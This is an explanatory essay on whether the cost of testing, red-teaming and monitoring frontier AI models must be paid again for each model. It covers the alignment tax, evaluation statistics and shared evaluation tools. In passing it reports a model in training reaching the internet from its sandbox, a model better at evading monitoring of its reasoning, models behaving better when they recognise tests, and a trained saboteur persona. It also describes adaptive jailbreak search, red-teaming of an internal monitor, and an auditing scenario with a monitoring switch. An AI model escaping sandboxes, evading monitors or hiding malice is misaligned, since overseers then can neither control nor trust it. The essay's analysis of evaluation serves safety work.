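# Whether the cost of testing and overseeing AI models must be paid again with every model

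## Which safety costs are paid once and which are paid again

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend money, computing power and staff time on making each model safe and on finding out how safe it is. Some of that spending produces methods, such as training techniques or testing software. A published method can commoditize, which means it becomes a standard good that anyone can obtain at close to the cost of copying it. The rest of the spending produces evidence about one particular model, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether a determined attacker can get past its filters. The same questions apply to the next model, so somebody may have to pay to answer them again.

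### One model, from training to use

GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's frontier model for the hardest projects, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is a convenient case because it followed its predecessor so closely. A system card is the document in which a developer reports the tests done on a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, less than eleven weeks later.

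Safety work begins in training. A model first learns from a very large amount of data, then goes through alignment training, which is meant to make it behave as its developer and users intend. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes keeping models in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from other systems, during the research stage. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access from its sandbox through a faulty network setting. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI now also wants safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier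 run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

Dangerous-capability evaluations take place before release and test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. OpenAI has separate evaluations for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement, and grades the results against thresholds called High and Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the grades as Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two areas. OpenAI had not previously released a model that reached High for self-improvement.

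The effort behind such a grade varies enormously. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, describes their practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Developers usually skip these assessments for models well below the frontier. For a modest upgrade, they can compare benchmark scores with those of a model they have already judged safe enough, which takes days because software does most of the work. When a model is near a threshold of concern, they test for bottlenecks, which are skills, such as laboratory technique, that experts think novices are held back by lacking. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. Threat simulations are far more demanding. Novices might attempt a safe stand-in for part of a weapons project, some with the model's help and some without. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource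 intensive and doubts that running one for every model is feasible or even informative.

Some exercises with human participants are repeated for new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had 16 people work with the model on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another 16 on one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September 2026, was 8.4 days, according to Anthropic's card as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

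Organisations outside the developer, known as third-party evaluators, also test its models or review its safety claims. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures what the most capable AI agents can do and looks for early signs that the companies building them could lose control. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses free tokens from them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK Cabinet Office, researches the risks of advanced AI and tests leading models before and after release. In June 2026 METR published a summary of a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September it published a summary of a separate one of Claude Opus 5.5. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give METR and three other evaluators access to its internal models and systems.

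AISI's testing combines one-off and repeated work. Looking back on its first year, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it reported that building its test suites had taken thousands of hours, and that it could then test a range of model families quickly. The suites can be reused, but each run tests only one model. AISI also publishes testing software, including a tool named Inspect, that anyone can use and build on.

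Each run has its own cost because results depend on the set-up, including the harness and the test-time compute. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a task. Test-time compute is the computation a model may use while working on a task, often counted in tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. The AI Security Institute has found that raising the cap on test-time compute changes measured capability, so a test with a low cap can understate what a model can do on hard tasks. METR often reports results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

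Red-teaming means deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to make a model or its safeguards fail. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and adjusted which high-risk requests the two models refuse. Red-teamers also attack the systems around a model. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks red-teaming OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

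Safeguards are measures around a model that block or limit harmful use, such as a classifier that screens requests and answers. Developers reuse many of them on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 lists the same expanded biological safeguards that it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic still tested the cyber safeguards on the new model, and it temporarily chose a wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. One model can also need more than one set of safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has the more permissive safeguards.

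Finally, monitoring means checking what a model does while it is in use, including its written reasoning where possible. This starts before customers use the model, because OpenAI's staff give models access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. The amount of material to check grows with use. A monitor may also need to be tested again when the model changes, because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

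### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of making and running an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. The word "tax" is slightly misleading, as markovial and Dakara point out in an Alignment Forum entry on the term, because the cost includes developer time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. Nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax were zero. If it were so high that aligned systems were useless, the only way to benefit from AI would be to use unaligned systems.

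Around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is capability that a model loses through alignment. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computation needed to win the capability back. If a developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must generate four answers on a tenth of all tasks, it pays for three extra answers on those tasks, which makes 30%. (Leike himself gives 40%, but that counts the one answer which the unaligned model would have needed anyway.)

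A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers, computation and payments to the people who rate answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He thought most of this expense did not depend on the model's size, and that aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort.

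A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3, this was about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months because it reused much of the code and data. He warned against extrapolating this trend because at some point the same techniques will no longer align more capable models.

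Leike's figures are one insider's estimates from an earlier period, and they cover only part of today's safety costs. His pipeline starts with collecting prompts and ends with human evaluation of the finished model. It doesn't include tests for biological-weapons risks, outside evaluators or the monitoring of staff who use the model internally.

He also drew a more durable distinction between recurring and one-time costs for alignment research done by AI systems. Each new generation of models may need a fixed amount of this research. If the computation for it costs 1% as much as developing the new model, even a 1,000% increase brings that share only to 11%. Or researchers may find a solution that works at any scale, in which case humanity pays for the discovery once and the only issue is whether it can raise the money in time.

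### Safety tax functions

In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a graph that can show both possibilities. For a technology that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, the graph plots the safety investment needed to avert the danger at each level of capability. For some problems the curve flattens. Once engineers had error-correcting codes, for example, they could keep applying them to noisy signals at trivial cost. For others the curve keeps climbing, as in computer security, where advances in the underlying systems open new routes for attack. Many real problems combine the two, requiring a major discovery and then a small, permanent expense.

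Cotton-Barratt measures safety and capability in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months invested, and the tax is the ratio of safety to capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology needs 10 units of safety investment once developers have put 100 into capability. The tax is then 10%. If those 10 units solve the safety problem permanently, the tax falls to 1% by the time capability investment reaches 1,000. If the safety investment needed grows in proportion to capability investment, it reaches 100 by that time and the tax is still 10%. He expects the tax typically to climb to a peak and later settle at some long-run level. For AI, he guesses that the peak comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

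Cotton-Barratt's curve adds up everything invested so far, so it combines the upfront cost of research with the cost of implementing the results. He acknowledges this in a note but sets it aside because he thinks the two are probably linked in practice. They need to be separated here because copying affects them very differently. If ten developers each have to test their own models, a 10% tax made up of those tests falls on all of them, but one made up of published research falls on the developer who did the research and hardly at all on the tenth to use it.

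### The bill as a sum

Four kinds of cost keep the two apart. A one-off cost pays for a method or tool that developers can then reuse. A per-model cost returns with each new model, whatever its amount of use. A per-deployment cost returns when a developer puts the same model to use with new tools, access or safeguards. A per-use cost grows with the amount of use, as the computation for monitoring does. Together they make

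**Total = R + N × E + D × S + u × Q**

where R is one-off research, N the number of models and E the cost of each, D the number of deployments and S the cost of each, and Q the units of use at a cost of u per unit. The following figures, in millions of dollars for one year, are invented.

| Term | Assumption | Developer that does the research | Developer that copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | research programme | 40 | 0 |
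| N × E | 4 models at 5 each | 20 | 20 |
| D × S | 10 deployments at 1 each | 10 | 10 |
| u × Q | 100 billion requests at $0.0003 each | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 100 | 60 |

A developer that copies existing methods avoids the one-time cost of 40 but still pays the recurring 60. If ten developers of this size shared a single research programme, they would together spend 640 instead of 1,000, and recurring costs would make up 94% of the total instead of 60%. As a field gets better at sharing its methods, recurring costs therefore make up a larger share of its safety spending, even if no test becomes more expensive.

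The division of costs between R and E also changes. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers write harder benchmarks when existing ones no longer separate one generation of models from the next. A test suite that costs 6 to build adds 1 to the cost of each model if it serves six models, but 3 if it must be replaced after two. A developer that releases models twice as often pays E twice as often, so its yearly bill can rise even as the cost of testing each model falls. The sum has no separate term for delay, but a developer can estimate the cost of lost days and add it to E.

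Developers can share R, so the dispute is over whether E, S and u will fall, stay the same or rise. If E doubles with each of the four models in the example, the developer that copied all its research pays 115, more than the pioneer paid in the table. If E falls to 1 and u to a tenth of its level, the same developer pays 17. Both cases are worth taking seriously, since harder tasks need more computation to test, while Anthropic has reported a steep fall in the cost of running its classifiers.

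Some people expect E, S and u to remain a substantial cost for every new model, because evidence about one model, unlike a method, does not carry over to the next. Others expect shared tools and automation to reduce these recurring costs, as publication did for the cost of research. Still others think the total is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, and that evaluators lack time with the models and access to them more than money.

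## The first view: methods can be copied, but evidence about a model cannot

On the first view, alignment methods will commoditize, but developers and evaluators will keep paying for evidence at every release.

### What it costs to copy a method

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the method behind InstructGPT. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

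OpenAI published its method for training InstructGPT and the amount of computation it used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that pretraining, in which GPT-3 learned from a large body of text, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second.) For the largest model, imitation training took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. Leike's guess of 5–20% in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is higher because it also covers researchers and raters. This small amount of extra training had a large effect. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A developer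 that copies the method can skip most of the research, but it still needs the data, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors.

Other groups have since published whole recipes. One of the most complete is in *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. About nine of those days went on post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Nine days on the full cluster would cost about $440,000, but the true figure is lower because some runs used only part of the cluster. The team spent some of this time comparing versions of the model to find the best settings for each base model, so even a free recipe can involve some work for each model.

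Smaller projects report lower figures. *Glasseek* (2026) gives a recipe for training a 9-billion-parameter model to search for information. The training took about 1,776 GPU-hours, or about $3,600 at the same price. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,205 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and 763 of reinforcement learning, not counting discarded or experimental runs. In a worked example, the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that the computation for RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost $7,500 to $9,600, excluding the cost of the people who write and rank answers.

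Most of this training improves reasoning, search or coding, so it is better evidence that post-training methods spread cheaply than that safety is cheap. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) is closer to alignment. It presents the first open version of a method that AI companies use to shape an assistant's personality. A developer writes about ten first-person statements describing the desired character. A larger model follows these statements as it writes sample answers, and a smaller model is trained to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then generates 12,000 reflections on its character and conversations with itself, and is trained on those too. The code, data and trained models are all public.

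### Why a test result belongs to one model

Open character training also shows why using a good method isn't evidence that a model is safe. Maiya and colleagues used it to give eleven personas to each of three small models. One persona is loving, and another is a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. The training had little or no effect on scores on common capability benchmarks. A customer who knew only that a model had gone through character training and scored well on those benchmarks couldn't tell whether it was the loving persona or the saboteur.

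The method carried over from model to model in one respect. Maiya and colleagues measured how strongly each of three models preferred to express about 150 character traits. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so the same statements produced similar assistants from different starting points. This is a good reason to expect a copied method to work roughly as it did for its inventors, though it does little to rule out a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

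Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) points out that the harness and the token budget also affect agent benchmark results. Studies with human participants can be just as sensitive to their set-up. Uplift studies, such as the threat simulations in the previous section, often report a ratio: the score of people who had a model's help divided by the score of those who didn't. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues collected these ratios from public studies. For drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, they list 2.1 from Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gives 1.5 for 3.7 Sonnet, 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. Neither entry has a sample size, so chance may account for some of the difference between the two figures for 3.7 Sonnet.

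Further training can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody planned. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 resisted automated attacks much better than Opus 4.8, but that the minor update Fable 5.1 lost most of the improvement. The models also had different weak points, so a single ranking would have hidden part of the change. The study advises operators not to rely on the previous release's assessment, even after a small upgrade. GPT-6.2 Astra also resists jailbreaks less well than its predecessor.

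According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), evaluators can still often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about parts of a system that have stayed the same. But claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the tested version changes materially, and a revised prompt or a new type of request can also make new evidence necessary. In the previous section's sum, the reusable items belong to R, and the new evidence belongs to E or S.

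*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the team behind Apertus, an open Swiss model, tests every release candidate by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. For risks such as biological weapons, the team also tests "abliterated" versions, in which the tendency to refuse has been removed, to check whether the dangerous ability is absent or only hidden by refusals. Three outside organisations get early access: a security company, the Swiss defence ministry's cyber campus and Spiez Laboratory, which looks at chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Even if an open project shares its methods, it may still have to organise all this testing for each candidate.

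### The argument premise by premise

The first view combines the work of several people, none of whom seems to have stated it in full. The evidence that methods can be copied cheaply comes from InstructGPT and the open recipes. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* and the red-team study provide the claim that evidence goes out of date. The prices come from Hugging Face, and the statistics come from Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The combined argument has five premises.

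| Premise | Main support | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can copy alignment methods for little | InstructGPT, Olmo 3, open character training | Hardly anyone, for current methods |
| A good method is not enough to show that a particular model is safe | The saboteur that Maiya and colleagues trained with the same method | Hardly anyone today, though a solution that worked at any scale would weaken it |
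| Evidence goes out of date when a developer changes the model materially | The setback from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | People on the second view, in part, who hope to predict results for new models from old ones |
| New evidence will remain expensive | Kaur's sample sizes, Hugging Face's prices | People on the second view, who expect shared tools and automation to cut the price |
| The expense is large enough to matter | The calculations below | People on the third view, who think that time and access are scarcer than money |

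The claim that evidence goes out of date is much easier to defend for a new generation of models than for a small update. Vaccaro and colleagues, who want uplift studies to become standard practice, worry that repeating full studies too often could stall the process, because a large one can take months. They suggest predicting the uplift of a minor new version from its benchmark scores. Researchers would then need new human trials only for spot checks and for versions whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. If the predictions proved accurate, they would remove much of the per-model cost that the first view assumes. This is still a proposal, and the studies available to fit a prediction formula are few and inconsistent.

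Hugging Face objects to the cost for a different reason. Companies, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run the same benchmarks on the same models. If they published their detailed results in a common format, later users could build on them and pay for fewer repeat tests. Somebody would still have to pay once for each new model, however, so the whole proposal is consistent with the first view.

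### How many trials a safety claim needs

Agents don't behave the same way every time. On τ-bench, a benchmark Hugging Face cites, success can drop from 60% in a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed in all eight runs. Evaluators need many more than eight runs to test for a rare and serious failure.

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model passes 520 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174.

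The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents on common benchmarks, spent $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or about $1.84 a run.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost at $1.84 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $5.5 million |

The cost in each row covers one claim about one model. A developer that wanted the 1-in-10,000 bound for ten kinds of harm and released four models a year would need 40 sets of trials a year, at a total cost of about $2.2 million. At 1 in a million, the same programme would cost $220 million. The weaker bound is hardly reassuring for a catastrophic failure, since a model that only just met it would fail about 100 times in a million requests of the tested kind.

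The calculation also holds only if no trial fails. If evaluators see one failure, the upper bound becomes about 4.7/n, and they need roughly 47,000 trials, at a cost of $87,000, to get back to 1 in 10,000. If the developer responds to the failure by retraining the model, the first view implies that evaluators must start the count again from zero.

The price of $1.84 is very rough. It is an average over nine models and nine benchmarks, most of which have little to do with safety, and the cost of a complete benchmark run varies by four orders of magnitude. Long tasks can cost far more than short questions. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports testers saying that good tests of security skills are becoming too expensive to build because they use so much computation. By contrast, 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $2,250 at the price Hugging Face gives for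 Claude Opus 4.1, $75 per million output tokens. The first view is therefore much stronger for agents that work through long tasks than for chatbots that refuse or answer a single question.

### What a clean result can prove

Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, approaches the same problem by considering how much a test result should change an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether a model's harm rate is elevated or at an acceptable level half as high. A test result should multiply the odds that the rate is elevated by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the rate is elevated divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds, given a fixed testing budget. The strongest evidence of safety a benchmark can provide is a result with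 no harmful answers.

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how common the harm would be. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 adversarial prompts. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, passing all 520 cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. An evaluator who gave the higher rate a 50% chance should lower that to about 7%. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, passing multiplies the odds by 0.77, and the same evaluator should go only from 50% to about 44%, because a model with either rate would probably pass.

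This leads to a boundary below which a clean sheet cannot provide the required evidence. Let N be the largest number of independent trials that evaluators can afford, r the acceptable rate as a fraction of the elevated one, and τ the factor to which the odds must fall (0.5 if they must halve). The lowest elevated rate at which a clean sheet is strong enough is then approximately

**p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))**

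The boundary falls as 1/N, so testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. With 100,000 trials, and with r and τ both at 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Those trials would cost $184,000 at the price above.

Halving the odds is a low standard. Kaur derives a stricter one from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should require the odds to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The second figure is about three times what the rule of three requires.

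Kaur then compared eight existing test suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 items, with these standards. Seven have at least 299 items, enough that a model with a true harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers. None has the 2,995 items needed for a harm rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would complete AdvBench without a harmful answer 59% of the time. The suites are worse at comparing two models. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, even the largest suite has only a 59% chance of detecting the difference.

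This audit assesses sample size more than test quality, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and the suites differ in the calculation only in their number of items. The eight suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, contains safe prompts and checks whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions. Even with more items, a test with no failures limits the failure rate only for the kind of prompts it contains. Applying that limit to real use requires assuming that real prompts are similar. When Kaur compared AdvBench and another adversarial suite with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't establish how well the suites represent real attackers.

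Kaur doesn't discuss money, and the results only partly support the first view. If a harm occurs in about one answer in a hundred, a few hundred prompts are enough to test for it. Anyone can download them, and running them on each new model costs very little. If the harm is far rarer, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The first view then holds only if that evidence is also specific to one model. This is plausible for a study with human participants, but less clear for an argument about how a training method works, which might apply to every model a developer trains the same way.

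### Attackers who adapt

All the sample sizes above assume independent trials. Even ordinary test suites tend to violate this assumption, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Kaur applies a standard correction for such clusters. If each template has 25 variations and the correlation between answers within a template is 0.1, 30,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 8,800 independent ones. Evaluators would then need around 102,000 trials to establish a 1-in-10,000 bound, and the cost would rise from $55,000 to $188,000.

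An attacker causes a deeper problem, because the attacker doesn't pick prompts at random. Suppose that one phrasing in ten million gets a model to explain something dangerous. Evaluators who run 30,000 random trials have about a 0.3% chance of finding one. An attacker can study each refusal, notice which phrasings come closest and adjust the next attempt, and so might succeed after a few hundred tries. The attacker can then reuse the successful prompt and share it with others. The failure rate for that request in actual use can rise from almost zero to almost 100%, even though the model hasn't changed. The evaluators' upper bound is still correct for random prompts, but it doesn't apply to prompts an attacker has chosen.

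Testers can respond by behaving like attackers, but this changes what counts as a trial. In Kaur's framework, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, basing each on the answer to the last, has completed one trial. A second trial must start over with another operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

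One such campaign can still provide strong evidence. In Kaur's example, a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would break acceptable models 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds only by a factor of 1.5. A campaign's usefulness therefore depends on the difference between the two rates, not just on a high success rate.

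These percentages are illustrative, and measuring the real ones takes more work. Evaluators need a reference model that they know is dangerous in the relevant way, to measure how often the campaign succeeds against it. Kaur says that developers often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Evaluators also need to know how often the campaign breaks an acceptably safe model, which is harder to establish. The estimate will be too optimistic if the new model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

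The reference models may be reusable, in which case they need to be built only once. The campaigns must be repeated for each new model unless evidence from the previous one still applies. With Kaur's favourable figures of 90% and 10%, three independent campaigns are enough to cut the odds by more than a factor of 100. The two people who red-teamed OpenAI's monitoring system took three weeks. At that rate, three campaigns would take 18 person-weeks of expert work for each model and each kind of harm.

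## The second view: shared tools and automation will make testing cheap too

People who expect the recurring costs to fall point out that a test suite is software, so once somebody has written it, others can copy it about as cheaply as they copy a training method. They accept that each model needs its own evidence, but they think this evidence is expensive today mainly because evaluators build their own tools, repeat one another's runs and do by hand what an AI model could do. If they are right, 18 person-weeks of red-teaming per model and harm is a poor guide to what the same evidence will cost in a few years.

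Most of the people who make this argument also build the tools, so they are well placed to know how much work the tools save, but they also have some reason to emphasize it.

### Shared software and shared results

Much of an evaluator's work is not specific to any one danger. Evaluators have to connect the test to each company's model, give the agent a sealed-off computer to work on, record what it does and score the result. Inspect, free testing software from the AI Security Institute (AISI), does these jobs for any test in its format. AISI says more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect.

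Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the evaluator gave up its own software for Inspect, a shared framework. After a three-month trial, Apollo decided to build all its new tests on Inspect. It expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure sandboxes, that its own staff would have needed months to build. It had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other frameworks. Switching meant possibly weeks of work to convert old tests and a longer wait for new features, but Apollo expected the benefits to outweigh these drawbacks.

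METR has added a layer, called Hawk, for large numbers of runs. *Inspect Hawk* describes how it works. A user lists tasks, agents and models in a single file, and Hawk runs every combination on Amazon's cloud, keeps the runs separate and stores the results in a searchable database. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR released Hawk as open source for others to use, including at least one government unit. The software is free, but users still pay for the cloud servers, some of which stay on even when no test is running.

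Evaluators share the tests as well. UK AISI created *Inspect Evals*, a public library of tests, with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The maintainers say on the funding site Manifund that the library had more than 90 tests as of September 2025 and that its users include METR, AISI and AISI's American counterpart, CAISI. The maintainers bring contributed tests up to a common standard and fix them as users report problems. This work needs continued funding, but it benefits all the users, so its cost belongs with the shared research cost R in the first section's sum rather than with the cost of each model.

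These tools make a run easier to set up, but evaluators still have to pay for the run itself unless they reuse someone else's results. The EvalEval Coalition has a common format for reusing results, called Every Eval Ever. It consists of a standard description of a test run, software that checks whether a file follows the standard, and converters for logs from Inspect and other common harnesses. A file in this format can include the prompt, the harness and the answers to individual questions, which a bare accuracy score leaves out.

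Hugging Face illustrates the possible saving with PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One run costs about $9,500. If four organisations each pay for the same run, they spend $38,000 in total, and sharing the first run would save $28,500. Hugging Face claims that using each expensive run twice would save more money than all the methods for shortening tests combined. It gives no calculation, but the claim is plausible for tests like PaperBench, which nobody knows how to shorten much.

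However, some of this duplication is useful, because an auditor who relies on the developer's own run is no longer checking whether the developer ran the test properly. As a compromise, the auditor could rerun a sample, such as two of the 20 papers, for about $950.

The more serious objection is that a public test can leak into the training data of later models, which may then score well because they have seen the answers. A review that Hugging Face cites found that, of 17 agent benchmarks, seven had no holdout set (test items that agent developers can't see in advance) and only five had one of the right kind. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the source of the previous section's figure of $1.84 a run, had to remove one of its agent set-ups in December 2025 because of leaked data.

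Test writers can keep some items private, but then other evaluators can't copy them, and part of the saving from sharing is lost. They can also publish a recipe for generating questions instead of a fixed list, so that each evaluator gets new ones. Bloom, an Anthropic tool described below, works this way and produces different scenarios on every run. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because generated tests can also end up in training data, but a developer can't train on questions that haven't been generated yet.

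### Testing on fewer items

Evaluators can also save money by asking fewer questions. This works best for static benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions that a model answers one at a time. In 2022, Stanford researchers spent roughly $100,000 running 30 models through 42 test scenarios for a project called HELM. Another group later found that 100 to 200 times less computation would have produced nearly the same ranking.

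If every model gets a question right, or every model gets it wrong, the question adds to the bill without affecting the ranking. Item response theory, a statistical method also used for school exams, helps to identify the questions that matter. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers estimate a and b from the answers of earlier models. They then give a new model a small set of representative questions, estimate θ and predict its score on the rest.

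The tinyBenchmarks project used this theory to reduce MMLU, an exam with 14,000 questions on many academic subjects, to 100 questions that estimate a model's score on the full exam with an error of about 2%. For comparison, a model that can answer half of the full exam would typically score about four percentage points too high or too low on 100 random questions.

The savings shrink as tests come closer to real work, according to the figures Hugging Face has collected.

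| Kind of test | What the evaluator pays for | Saving that preserves the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | One answer per question | 100 to 200 times |
| Agent benchmark | A long series of actions per task | 2 to 3.5 times |
| Test that trains models | One or more training runs per task | No general method |

The best method so far for cutting the cost of testing agents is to keep only the tasks that earlier agents completed 30–70% of the time. It would reduce the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to between $11,000 and $20,000. But agents' results vary between runs, and running every task eight times would raise the original cost to $320,000. Even with the largest saving, eight runs would cost about $91,000, more than twice the cost of running the full set of tasks once.

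Tests that involve training are hard to shorten. To evaluate one new model design on The Well, a collection of scientific datasets, a researcher has to train it 80 times for 12 hours each, at a total cost of about $2,400. Some tests of this kind are cheaper. A single pass of METR's RE-Bench, which has agents do seven research-engineering tasks, costs $140 to $840. Occasionally, all the training can be done in advance. NAS-Bench-101 used more than 100 chip-years to train a large set of model designs, and other researchers can now look up the results for those designs instead of repeating the training. They still have to train any design outside the set.

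All these savings come from methods that preserve the ranking of models, which is much easier than putting an upper limit on how often a rare danger occurs. Suppose a model passes all 14,000 independent prompts in a safety suite. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 4,700. If it had passed a test of only 100 of those prompts, the bound would be about 3 in 100. The shorter test might rank ten models correctly and still miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand requests.

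The method for agents has another weakness in tests of dangerous capabilities. It discards any task that no earlier agent has completed, because such a task can't help rank those agents. But an evaluator needs to know when an agent first succeeds at a task like breaking into a well-defended network.

Short tests are still useful for deciding where to spend money. Flash-HELM, a version of HELM, runs cheap tests on every model and then uses more computation to test the top candidates. Developers already test for dangerous capabilities in a similar way, as the first section described. Short tests may save even more during training. Pythia, a family of 16 research models, includes 154 intermediate versions of each, or 2,464 in total, and testing that many versions can cost more than training the models.

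### AI models as auditors

Labour is still a large part of the cost, and AI models can now do some of the work. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that uses two AI models to test a third. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation. In one example, an administrator asks an AI system to review a hospital patient's case. The files contain a monitoring setting that the AI system could switch off and a memo revealing that managers shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments.

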